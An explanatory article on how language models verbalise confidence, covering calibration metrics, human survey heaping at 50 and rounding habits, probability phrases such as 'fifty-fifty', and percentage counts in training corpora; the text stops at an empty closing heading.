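# Stock probability phrases and bias in the confidence that language models state

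## How a language model states its confidence

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who rely on a model's answers often ask it how likely an answer is to be right. The model's reply, a number or a phrase, is its stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized or verbal confidence.

Suppose a user asks a language model what year the Suez Canal opened and how confident it is, as a percentage. The model writes "1869" and then "95%". The year is correct. The 95% may reflect something the network computed about its own chance of being right, a number that often follows the word "confidence" in human writing regardless of the question, or some mixture of the two.

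Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models do not expose the probabilities behind their words. For many users, the stated number is therefore the only available measure of a model's confidence. Benchmarks also use this number. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level questions, prompts each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and Scale AI's public leaderboard for the test computes an error score from those numbers.

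### From scores to a written number

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Depending on the model, "95" is one token or two. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, its probability is

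$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

Suppose the model has written "1869. Confidence:" and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "95" with a logit of 6.0, "90" with 5.5 and "73" with 2.0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. A program that always picks the most probable token will write 95 every time, while one that samples according to these probabilities will write 95 in about 62 runs out of 100 and 73 in about one.

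The 0.62 is a token probability, the probability that the next piece of text will be "95". It is not the model's confidence in 1869. A model could put a probability of 0.99 on the token "50".

Softmax treats "95" like any other token. It doesn't link the number to the chance that the canal opened in 1869, so any link must come from what the network learned in training about when to give "95" a high score. The score could be high because the question and answer resemble cases that the model gets right, or because 95 is a common reply to a request for confidence, and the finished text would look the same in either case.

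### Other ways to measure confidence

Researchers compare the confidence number a model states with measures that do not depend on what the model writes about itself. *Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts methods for measuring confidence into four families: using output probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence, comparing repeated answers, and reading the model's internal state.

Logit-based confidence is calculated from a model's output probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies softmax to the logits, rescales the probabilities of A, B, C and D to sum to one, and takes the largest as the confidence. For a free answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens. If "18" had a probability of 0.90 and "69" had a probability of 0.95 after it, the answer "1869" would have a confidence of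 about 0.86.

When a model answers in free text, the probability it assigns to an answer applies to that particular wording rather than to the claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a claim with many possible paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them, even if the model hardly ever contradicts the claim. A false sentence can also have a high probability because each word fits well with its neighbours. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

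Another logit-based measure, P(True), avoids the wording problem by reducing the model's judgement of an answer to one token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and the model's own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the probability of "(A)" as P(True). The measure still depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%.

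Agreement among repeated samples needs no access to the model's scores at all. One asks the same question $m$ times, with random drawing switched on, and counts how often the answer $a$ comes back:

$$c(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the sampled answer $a_j$ matches and zero otherwise. If 17 of 20 samples give 1869, the confidence is 0.85. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses this formula, with an example of 20 samples. The method requires many runs per question, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

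The last family of methods uses the network's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. Researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to predict some quantity from these activations. For confidence, they record the activations for many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the mark. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information that predicts whether the answer is right, whatever the model goes on to write. This information can be called an internal estimate. Kumaran and colleagues found related information in the activations just after the answer, which predicted the model's later stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did.

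The Suez answer could come with a stated confidence of 95%, a token-based probability of 0.86, a sample agreement of 0.85, and further values from P(True) and a probe. These values may differ, and one then has to find out which of them best reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition: among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be correct.

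$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

A calibrated model should be right on 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence. One answer therefore can't show whether a model is calibrated. The Suez answer was right, but 95% may still have been far too high for questions of that kind.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with a weight for the size of the bin:

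$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with ten answers, in which each stated number forms its own bin.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

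The ECE is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.00 = 0.63, which is terrible. The model was right three times out of ten, but its average confidence was 93%.

The stated confidences still help separate right answers from wrong ones. The one answer at 100% was right, two of the four at 95% were right, and all five at 90% were wrong. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Three right and seven wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer at 100% scores seven points because its confidence is higher than that of every wrong answer. The two right answers at 95% score six points each, with one point for each of the five wrong answers at 90% and half a point for each of the two wrong answers at 95%. The total is 19 out of 21,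 or about 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

If the same model had written 5%, 50% and 95% in place of 90%, 95% and 100%, the order of the answers and the AUROC would be unchanged, and the ECE would fall to 0.03. If it had written 95% for all ten answers, the ECE would be 0.65 and the AUROC exactly 0.5, because every pair would tie. A habit of writing high round numbers can therefore raise all the stated confidences, which one can correct afterwards, or give the same number to answers with different chances of being right, so that the number no longer distinguishes them.

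Good ranking with bad calibration also occurs in practice. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, but the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved three of the eight problems it had rated at 80–89% and only two of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of them on linked problems, but the overconfidence is clear. The model also had to forecast its success before attempting each problem, which is harder than judging an answer it has already given.

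A model can also have low calibration error while its stated confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues report that GPT-4, working step by step through a set of school mathematics problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but its confidence was useless for finding the wrong answers because it was the same for every answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an extreme case, a model that is always wrong, always states 0% confidence, and has no calibration error.

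*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested small models of the Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions. Confidence labels such as "fairly confident", converted to probabilities, had about half the ECE of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070). But the converted labels stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, and sample agreement was about twice as good at separating groups of answers with different accuracy. Sample agreement also had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171, where lower is better). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it rewards both calibration and separation. A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence varies with the question.

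### Early work on stated confidence

Lin and colleagues were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples, each with a question, GPT-3's own answer and a percentage. The percentage was GPT-3's actual success rate on that type of problem, so the model was learning about its own accuracy and had no human phrase to copy. In one illustration, the model answers 897 to "What is 952 – 55?" and gives 61%. On new questions with several correct answers, the stated percentages had a lower squared error than the token probabilities of the answers (22.0 against 37.4, on a scale of 0 to 100). On multiplication and division, the stated percentages had a higher error (15.5 against 10.4).

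The trained model had learned to tie its percentages to its success rate, but Lin and colleagues add in a footnote that it seemed to write a percentage such as 96% only if that exact token had appeared in its training examples.

Kadavath and colleagues, working at Anthropic in the same year, mostly did not have models write their confidence as numbers. Besides using P(True), they trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They considered having the model write this prediction as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but saw no major gain in early experiments and instead read the prediction from an output added to the network.

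In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 to state their confidence as a number, without special training to do so. After their initial training on raw text, these models had gone through post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human ratings. On three sets of factual questions, the stated numbers were typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples, though less consistently for Llama 2.

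Xiong and colleagues tested five models on a wider range of tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. When simply asked for their confidence, the models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and even GPT-4 had an average AUROC of only 0.63. The researchers noted that people talk about confidence in much the same way, and suggested that models "might be imitating human expressions".

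### Two claims to keep apart

That remark joins an observation to an explanation, and the two need different evidence.

Models write some confidence numbers far more often than others, a pattern called heaping that can be checked by counting. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and got 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) shows strong clustering on round numbers in newer models, including GPT-5.2. Heaping alone does not prove a number prior, meaning a tendency to write certain numbers regardless of the question, because a model that was correct about 95% of the time on every question should write 95 often. The case for a number prior is stronger when the same few values appear on both easy and hard questions.

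One proposed explanation for the heaping is that models learn it from stock phrases. A stock phrase is a fixed expression of probability, such as "fifty-fifty", "ninety-nine percent sure" or "one in a million", whose number people often do not mean literally. The idea is plausible because models learn from human text, which contains such phrases. But the resemblance that Xiong and colleagues noticed would also appear if models had learned the human habit of rounding to fives and tens, or if post-training had rewarded answers that sound sure. To single out the phrases, one would have to show that changing how often they appear in a model's training text changes the numbers it writes. The evidence for heaping is much stronger than the evidence that stock phrases cause it.

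Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) go further than either claim. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, they see good evidence that any link between accuracy and stated confidence is "simply a result of spurious features in training data". The conjecture study counts against the crudest version of that view, because numbers chosen by habit alone would rank solved and unsolved problems no better than chance. But the model may still have been responding to some surface feature of the problems that correlates with difficulty.

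## What probability phrases mean to people and to models

To explain why too many people answered 50 in surveys, psychologists in the 1990s proposed that a stock phrase can lead people to give a particular number. They could test this idea by changing the form of the question and by asking people what they had meant.

### Fifty-fifty and the excess of 50s

Several surveys that asked people to fill in the percent chance of an event had a conspicuous cluster of answers at 50, even when the event was unlikely, such as dying from breast cancer. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) traced this "blip" to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which can mean that two outcomes are equally likely but which people also use when they have no idea. Someone who doesn't know the risk of dying from breast cancer may think "fifty-fifty" and write 50 without believing that half of all women die of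 the disease.

In their two studies, the surplus of 50s vanished when people answered on a scale that showed the possible answers. People who really believed in a 50% chance could have picked 50% on that scale too, so the surplus came from having people fill in a blank, not from their beliefs about the risk. The studies are weaker evidence that the phrase "fifty-fifty" caused the surplus. A visible scale may stop people from thinking in such phrases, but it also shows other numbers to people who might not have looked for a more precise answer than 50, and that alone could reduce the number of 50s.

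In a follow-up study, *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) asked a large sample of adolescents and adults about risks. Some questions were about the risk to one individual, others about the percentage of a population that the event would affect. People wrote 50 less often when the question was about a population. This fits how people use the phrase "fifty-fifty", which they say about a single case and hardly ever about a share of a population. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers wrote 50 more often, as did people judging events over which they felt little control.

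*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, and then to indicate whether the number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. Respondents explained a 50 as "don't know" more often than other numbers. Less educated and less numerate respondents used 50 more, and their greater tendency to say "don't know" accounted for the link. The "don't know" answers were also worse measurements, with weaker correlations with the respondent's age, diseases and visits to specialists, all of which bear on survival. This is good evidence that 50 often means "no idea", but it doesn't show that respondents thought of the words "fifty-fifty" before giving the number.

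In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) estimated how many 50s are empty in this sense. He used a survey from 1999 to 2001 that asked Americans what $1,000 in a mutual fund might be worth in a year. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and then the percent chance that the investment would exceed each of several thresholds. Suppose someone gave $600 and $1,100, and one of the thresholds was $500. Since $500 is below the lowest value the person thought possible, the answer should be close to 100, and 50 makes little sense.

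By looking for contradictions of this kind, Gouret found that at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. But the 50s made up at most 70% of the answers he identified as uninformative, and the rest were mainly other multiples of five and ten. So people with no idea also write numbers such as 20 or 85, which the phrase "fifty-fifty" can't explain.

*What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) presents two procedures for correcting data that already contain too many 50s. Both estimate how many people would have answered 50 on a numeric scale and then redistribute the excess. For instance, if 250 of 1,000 people had written 50 in the blank and the estimate for a numeric scale was 100, the procedure would move the other 150 answers to other values. The researchers validated both procedures on their own earlier data, then used them to adjust for excess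 50s in judgments by experts on groundwater pollution and on bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up pollution.

The excess at 50 also appears when people interpret somebody else's forecast. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people a made-up intelligence report on 1,000 displaced civilians and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. Some people read that an outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", some read the same word with a range such as 60–90%, and some read only the range. The excess was smaller in the two versions with numbers than in the version with only the word. The forecast said that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, which may have suggested 50 to some readers, but this doesn't explain the difference because all three versions used that wording.

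These findings give a way to recognise the habit in a language model. If a model had picked up the loose use of "fifty-fifty", it would state 50% confidence when it was only guessing. Its accuracy at that confidence level would then be near 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions and could be close to zero on open questions.

### Rounding as a rival explanation

Economists who use the same kind of survey have a simpler explanation for many of the popular numbers: people round. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) studied answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people. They proposed reading each number as an interval whose width depends on the person's other answers. If all of a respondent's answers are multiples of ten, a 30 may stand for anything from 25 to 35. If some are numbers like 35 and 85, the 30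 is probably more exact. They suggested that people may round to keep communication simple, to convey that they know only roughly, or both.

How finely people round a probability depends on where it falls on the scale. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, used answers to the same survey from 2002 to 2014. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. A typical respondent in the first group might answer 5 and 85 to two questions and 30 and 60 to two others, rounding to the nearest five near the ends and to the nearest ten in the middle. People also used 25 and 75 more than other numbers ending in five. Their rounding habits were quite stable from one wave of the survey to the next.

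In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) break the answers down by question. The table gives the share of all responses that fell on particular numbers.

| Percent chance that ... | 50 | 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the stock market will be up in a year | 33.5% | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| health will limit the person's work in the next 10 years | 31.1% | 14.4% | 15.3% |
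| the person will live to 75 or more | 21.9% | 12.0% | 20.4% |
| the person will move to a nursing home in 5 years | 12.0% | 6.2% | 42.6% |
| the person will receive $2,500 from others over 10 years | 2.1% | 2.3% | 72.3% |

If everyone rounded to the nearest ten and true beliefs were spread evenly over the middle of the scale, 50 would be about as common as 40 or 60. On the stock market question it was more than six times as common as the average of the four other tens, so rounding to tens can't fully explain those answers. Some people who answered 50 may really have thought that the market was equally likely to rise or fall. Others may have rounded to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100, although only 2% to 10% of respondents, depending on the wave and the set of questions, used just those three values throughout. Others may have meant that they had no idea. These groups can't be told apart from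 the counts, so in 2008 the Health and Retirement Study began asking some people who had answered 50 whether they thought the outcomes were equally likely or were unsure.

The two accounts overlap at 50. A person who knows nothing about a risk could report 50 as the midpoint of an interval from 0 to 100. An economist would call that extreme rounding, while a psychologist might interpret that answer as "fifty-fifty". The accounts differ on other numbers. Rounding explains why people write 20, 75 and 95, without needing a stock phrase for each, and why they so rarely give answers that are not multiples of five. On the question about living to 75, non-multiples of five between 26 and 74 made up only 0.1% of responses.

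People round less coarsely near 0 and 100 than near 50, which matters for language models because their stated confidence is mostly high. On the same question, 4.2% of responses were 5, 15, 85 or 95, but only 1.0% were 35, 45, 55 or 65. A model trained on text with similar rounding habits could write 95 far more often than 55 even if probability phrases had no influence on it. The comparison is loose because these people were forecasting events in their lives and in the economy, not rating their own answers to factual questions.

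### "Ninety-nine percent sure" and "one in a million"

Other numerical phrases are used as loosely as "fifty-fifty" but mean something different. People who say they are "ninety-nine percent sure" they locked the door use the number for emphasis, and they leave out the last one percent to admit politely that they could be wrong. They have not counted how often such beliefs turn out to be wrong. If the phrase were taken literally, they should be wrong once in every hundred such remarks, and few people would accept that as a fair test of what they said.

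"One in a million" usually means that a chance is negligible. Its literal value is 0.0001%, which a whole-number percentage scale cannot express. The closest answer is 0, meaning impossible, and the next is 1, which is 10,000 times too large. Similarly, if a model gave its answer a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, its confidence would be 99.9999%, and it would have to write 100. The phrase could therefore influence a model's numbers without anyone being able to tell from them, because a 100 could also come from complete certainty or from rounding up 99.6.

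The survey researchers tested "fifty-fifty", but the reading of the other two phrases rests on ordinary usage. According to *An Interpretation of Focal Point Responses as Nonadditive Beliefs*, researchers seem to agree that people who answer 0 or 100 usually do not mean that they are certain. The paper also describes how people in the Health and Retirement Study judged their chance of working past 62. Those who had always answered 0 or 100 were quite accurate, while those who moved to 0 or 100 only as they approached that age gave answers that were too extreme.

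How a small probability is written also affects how people perceive it. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants perceived a risk as higher when it was shown as a number out of 1,000 than as a probability, though the gap shrank when they learned more about the risk's context. "One in a thousand" may therefore suggest a higher risk than "0.1%".

If language models took their confidence numbers from "fifty-fifty", they should state 50 too often. "Ninety-nine percent sure" should lead to too many 99s, and "one in a million" to too many 0s or 100s. None of these phrases leads directly to 90 or 95. Xiong and colleagues mostly got high multiples of five from models, and these look more like human rounding near the top of the scale than like any of the phrases. Technical expressions such as "95% confidence interval" might also contribute, but people who use them mean the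 number literally, so they are not stock phrases in the same sense.

### How models translate phrases into numbers

Models could hardly imitate how people use probability phrases without learning roughly which numbers people attach to them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues tested whether models had learned these numbers, using 14 phrases, including "almost certain", "possible" and "unlikely". They first showed 94 people sentences such as one in which Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable Maria thought the statement was. The participants knew nothing about the boss's pets, so they had to base their answers on the phrase. They chose from the multiples of five between 0 and 100. The researchers then gave the same task to ten language models.

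Each reply's score was the percentage of people who had given the same number for that phrase. If 30% of people chose 80 for "likely", a reply of 80 scored 30, and a number nobody had chosen scored zero. Always giving the most popular human number would have earned an average of 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6 because they often disagreed. GPT-4 averaged 24.4 and Gemini 25.4, while two small models, OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B), averaged 11.1 and 8.1. Seven of the ten models matched the population significantly better than the average person did.

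The models' replies were also more concentrated on a few numbers than people's were, partly because the researchers mostly took each model's single most probable reply. Drawing replies at random produced more variety for most of the models, but not for GPT-4. A model can therefore learn the typical human number for a phrase but lose most of the variation between people.

The match was worse when the models could judge whether the statement itself was true. The researchers turned 30 easy quiz questions into 60 statements, some true and some false, and attributed them to speakers in the same way. If Maria thinks something is "likely", her confidence should be the same whether or not she is right. People's agreement score fell by 0.9 points on these statements, and the models' by an average of 4.3. The six best models' numbers averaged 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones.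 This gap depended heavily on the phrase. It was 49.5 points for "possible" but averaged 5.7 for "uncertain", with most models close to that average.

This bias also affects ordinary writing tasks. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two invented studies with the same structure, in which scientists thought a claim was "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the claim when it was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" when the claim was that early vaccination raises the chance of autism.

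The models gave the same phrase different numbers depending on whether the claim was true. Information about the claim was clearly affecting the number, even though the task called for ignoring it. This is evidence against the idea that stated confidence comes from a simple lookup from phrases to numbers. Belem and colleagues left open where the models learned the numbers people give these phrases, having found no similar tasks in the available datasets for instruction tuning and human feedback. Ordinary human text is an obvious candidate, but their experiment didn't vary what the models were trained on.

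*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how models interpret 17 "words of estimative probability" with the answers of 123 people in an existing survey. The term goes back to Sherman Kent of the CIA, who surveyed what readers understood by the phrases in intelligence reports. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median was 15 percentage points away from the human median for "likely" and 10 points away for "probable" and "unlikely". The medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

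The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Belem and colleagues tested whether a model is closer to the population than a typical person is, and a model can pass that test while being 10 points off for some phrases. Both studies found that good models have learned the rough order of common phrases and roughly where each falls on the probability scale.

"About even" is the phrase on Tang and colleagues' list closest to "fifty-fifty", and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave it the same median number as people did. But this match is little evidence of whether models overuse 50 as people do in surveys. Asking for a translation of a phrase prompts a literal answer, whereas the surplus 50s came from people who had to produce a number of their own and fell back on "fifty-fifty" because they didn't know the answer. A model that translates every phrase perfectly might write 50 to mean "no idea" all the time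 or never.

The probability a model assigns to a phrase also depends on the language of the prompt. When Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and by 40 for GPT-4. This may be partly because *huáiyí*, a common Chinese verb for "doubt", can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is likely. For most phrases the change was much smaller.

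Models are worse at turning numbers into phrases than at turning phrases into numbers. In one of Tang and colleagues' questions, GPT-4 was given the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely another was to be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, so "likely" or "maybe" would be reasonable answers and "almost certainly" would not. GPT-4 did better than chance on all such tests, but it often gave the same phrase across a series of questions whose answers should have become steadily more certain.

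Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, found a similar weakness in nine models, mostly small ones but also GPT-5.4. They gave each model 100 simulated probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or a severe drug reaction, and asked it to choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models generally picked the same phrase when given the same input again, but they sometimes used a weaker phrase for a higher probability or left some phrases unused. "Miscalibrated" in the title refers to these faults, not to accuracy on real questions. The subject of the forecast also affected the choice of phrase. Giving the models the central probability directly made them less sensitive to the subject but did not solve the problem, so at least part of the difficulty was in choosing the words.

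### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model's probability phrases could be useful even if they didn't mean what people mean by them. If a model was right 65% of the time when it wrote "fairly certain", a user could learn to read the phrase as 65%. This would work only if the phrase corresponded to the same accuracy across subjects.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, checked this with seven models and seven sets of questions, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine and law. They let each model answer in its own words and computed its accuracy for every phrase it used. For example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase had a value of 64.5% on that set. The researchers then used the values from one group of questions to predict accuracy on another.

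The phrases had an average calibration error of 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 17.7 on questions from a different set. When the models stated numbers instead, their error was 16.6. The phrases did better than the numbers only within the same set, because the researchers had first measured what probability each phrase corresponded to on similar questions, while they used the numbers as the models gave them.

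The accuracy of answers given with a phrase rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on a set of questions, with an average correlation of 0.76. "Fairly certain" therefore meant something like "about as likely to be right as my other answers here". The confidence labels that Ghosh and colleagues tested behaved in much the same way. The order of the phrases also changed between sets of questions, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. More accurate models used their phrases more consistently.

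Accuracy may be a harsh standard, since a model can be sincerely confident and wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore compared phrases with agreement among repeated samples. They had each of 13 models answer a question, sampled $K$ more answers, and asked another model which of these contradicted each sentence in the original answer. The value of a phrase $E$ is the average agreement over the $S$ sentences that contain it:

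$$\text{value}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ containing } E}\left(1 - \frac{\text{number of samples that contradict } s}{K}\right)$$

If a model writes "I think the canal opened in 1869" and 3 of 20 further samples contradict it, that sentence contributes 0.85 to the value of "I think".

Across 11 sets of questions, the result was similar to that for accuracy. For GPT-5, the value of a phrase on one set of questions differed from the agreement on new questions from that set by an average of 0.11, and from the agreement on other sets by 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had very similar values, which was common among the models. Their sample agreement ranged from nearly 0 to 1 within most sets of questions, yet the average values of their phrases lay within a narrow band. Larger models did seem to have several distinct levels of confidence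 within it.

In most of these models, whether a sentence contained a hedge was a more dependable sign of confidence than which hedge it contained. The order of the phrases held up better than in the accuracy study when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase of its own, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most models. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

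## Percentages and stock phrases in training text

A model can copy a human habit with numbers only if the habit occurs in its training text. Developers take most of that text from the web, and researchers can count how often each percentage appears in published collections of it, called corpora. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) first proposed, in *Navigating the Grey Area*, that language models pick up loose uses of percentages from their training text. They argued that people often use "100%" for emphasis, and that models trained on such text may not treat the number as literal.

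### The percentages people write

Zhou and colleagues counted how often each percentage appeared in the first million documents of the Pile, a large public corpus from 2020. The counts spiked at 50%, 95% and 100%, with another peak at 0% and smaller ones at the other multiples of five.

Zhou and colleagues listed several possible sources of the spikes. Web pages are full of code such as "width:100%", which makes a picture or column fill the available space. Sellers describe food as "100% organic", and scientists write "95% confidence interval". People may also exaggerate or use a colloquial number when they say how sure they are. The researchers did not work out how much each source contributes, so idioms could account for a large part of a spike or almost none of it.

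A model learns what tends to follow a given piece of text, so percentages in page-layout code probably have little effect on the number it writes after "Confidence:". A more useful count would include only percentages that people attach to their own beliefs.

The Pile count also only partly matches models' answers. *Rescaling confidence* reports that models most often state 90, 95 or 100, and the Pile count has spikes at both 95 and 100. But it also has a spike at 50, and the models that Xiong and colleagues tested mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100. A model that wrote percentages in proportion to their frequency in the Pile would state 50% confidence far more often than those models did.

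Some numbers also appear more often than others in text from outside the web. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2024) examined more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, which includes conversations, lectures, fiction and academic books. Smaller numbers were more frequent, and so were multiples of five and ten.

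How often people write a given percentage varies with the kind of text. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) compared 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. The number 100 was especially common in the news, often in quotations from people who said they were absolutely certain. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Ulmer and colleagues excluded percentages above 100, as in "I am 1000% certain", which were rare.

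The extra 50s in books and Reddit comments might come from people who wrote 50 because they had no idea, as in the surveys. But a count of 50s doesn't distinguish those guesses from reported proportions, such as "50% of voters stayed at home."

Neither team counted the stock phrases. A search for percentages misses "fifty-fifty" and "one in a million", and it misses "ninety-nine percent sure" when people spell out the number. No one seems to have measured how often these phrases occur in training text or how often people attach them to factual claims.

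### How people use "100%" and "I'm sure"

Zhou and colleagues also read more than 500 uses of "100%" in the Pile. After setting aside code and similar uses, they sampled 50 from questions posted online and 50 from answers. In 44 of the 100, the writer used "100%" with a negation, as in "never be 100% accurate". Half of these, 14 in questions and 8 in answers, expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three writers meant they were completely certain.

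This is the most direct evidence of how people use a confidence idiom in training text, and it doesn't favour the simplest version of the theory. People in the sample mostly used the idiom to deny full confidence. Copying that usage would lead a model to write "I'm not 100% sure", and does little to explain a bare "100%" after an answer. People claimed complete certainty so rarely in these posts that copying them is a weak explanation for models that state 100%. The sample is small, however, so the true share of such claims could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and the news articles that Ulmer and colleagues searched seem to contain more of them.

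Zhou and colleagues then counted phrases of certainty and doubt on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that is part of the Pile. Phrases of certainty were 2.7 times as common in questions as in answers, while hedges were about twice as common in answers. They concluded that people tend to sound certain when they ask for information and to hedge when they provide it. A model could then learn that language that sounds certain is a poor sign of a correct answer.

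Their detailed counts support only the part about hedges. The table gives uses per million words.

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Six other phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure" and "it must be" | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Four other hedges, such as "it could be" | 60.1 | 133.5 |

The phrase "I know" accounts for the whole difference in how common phrases of certainty are in questions and answers. Someone asking for help may write "I know this is a basic question", which doesn't express confidence in an answer. The difference in hedges does not depend on "I think", since the other four hedges are also about twice as common in answers.

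Even a phrase such as "I'm sure" often doesn't express confidence in an answer. In 34 of 100 questions containing it, the writer was admitting ignorance or trying to fit in, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In another 22, the writer was ruling something out to narrow down a problem.

### Percentages that models read

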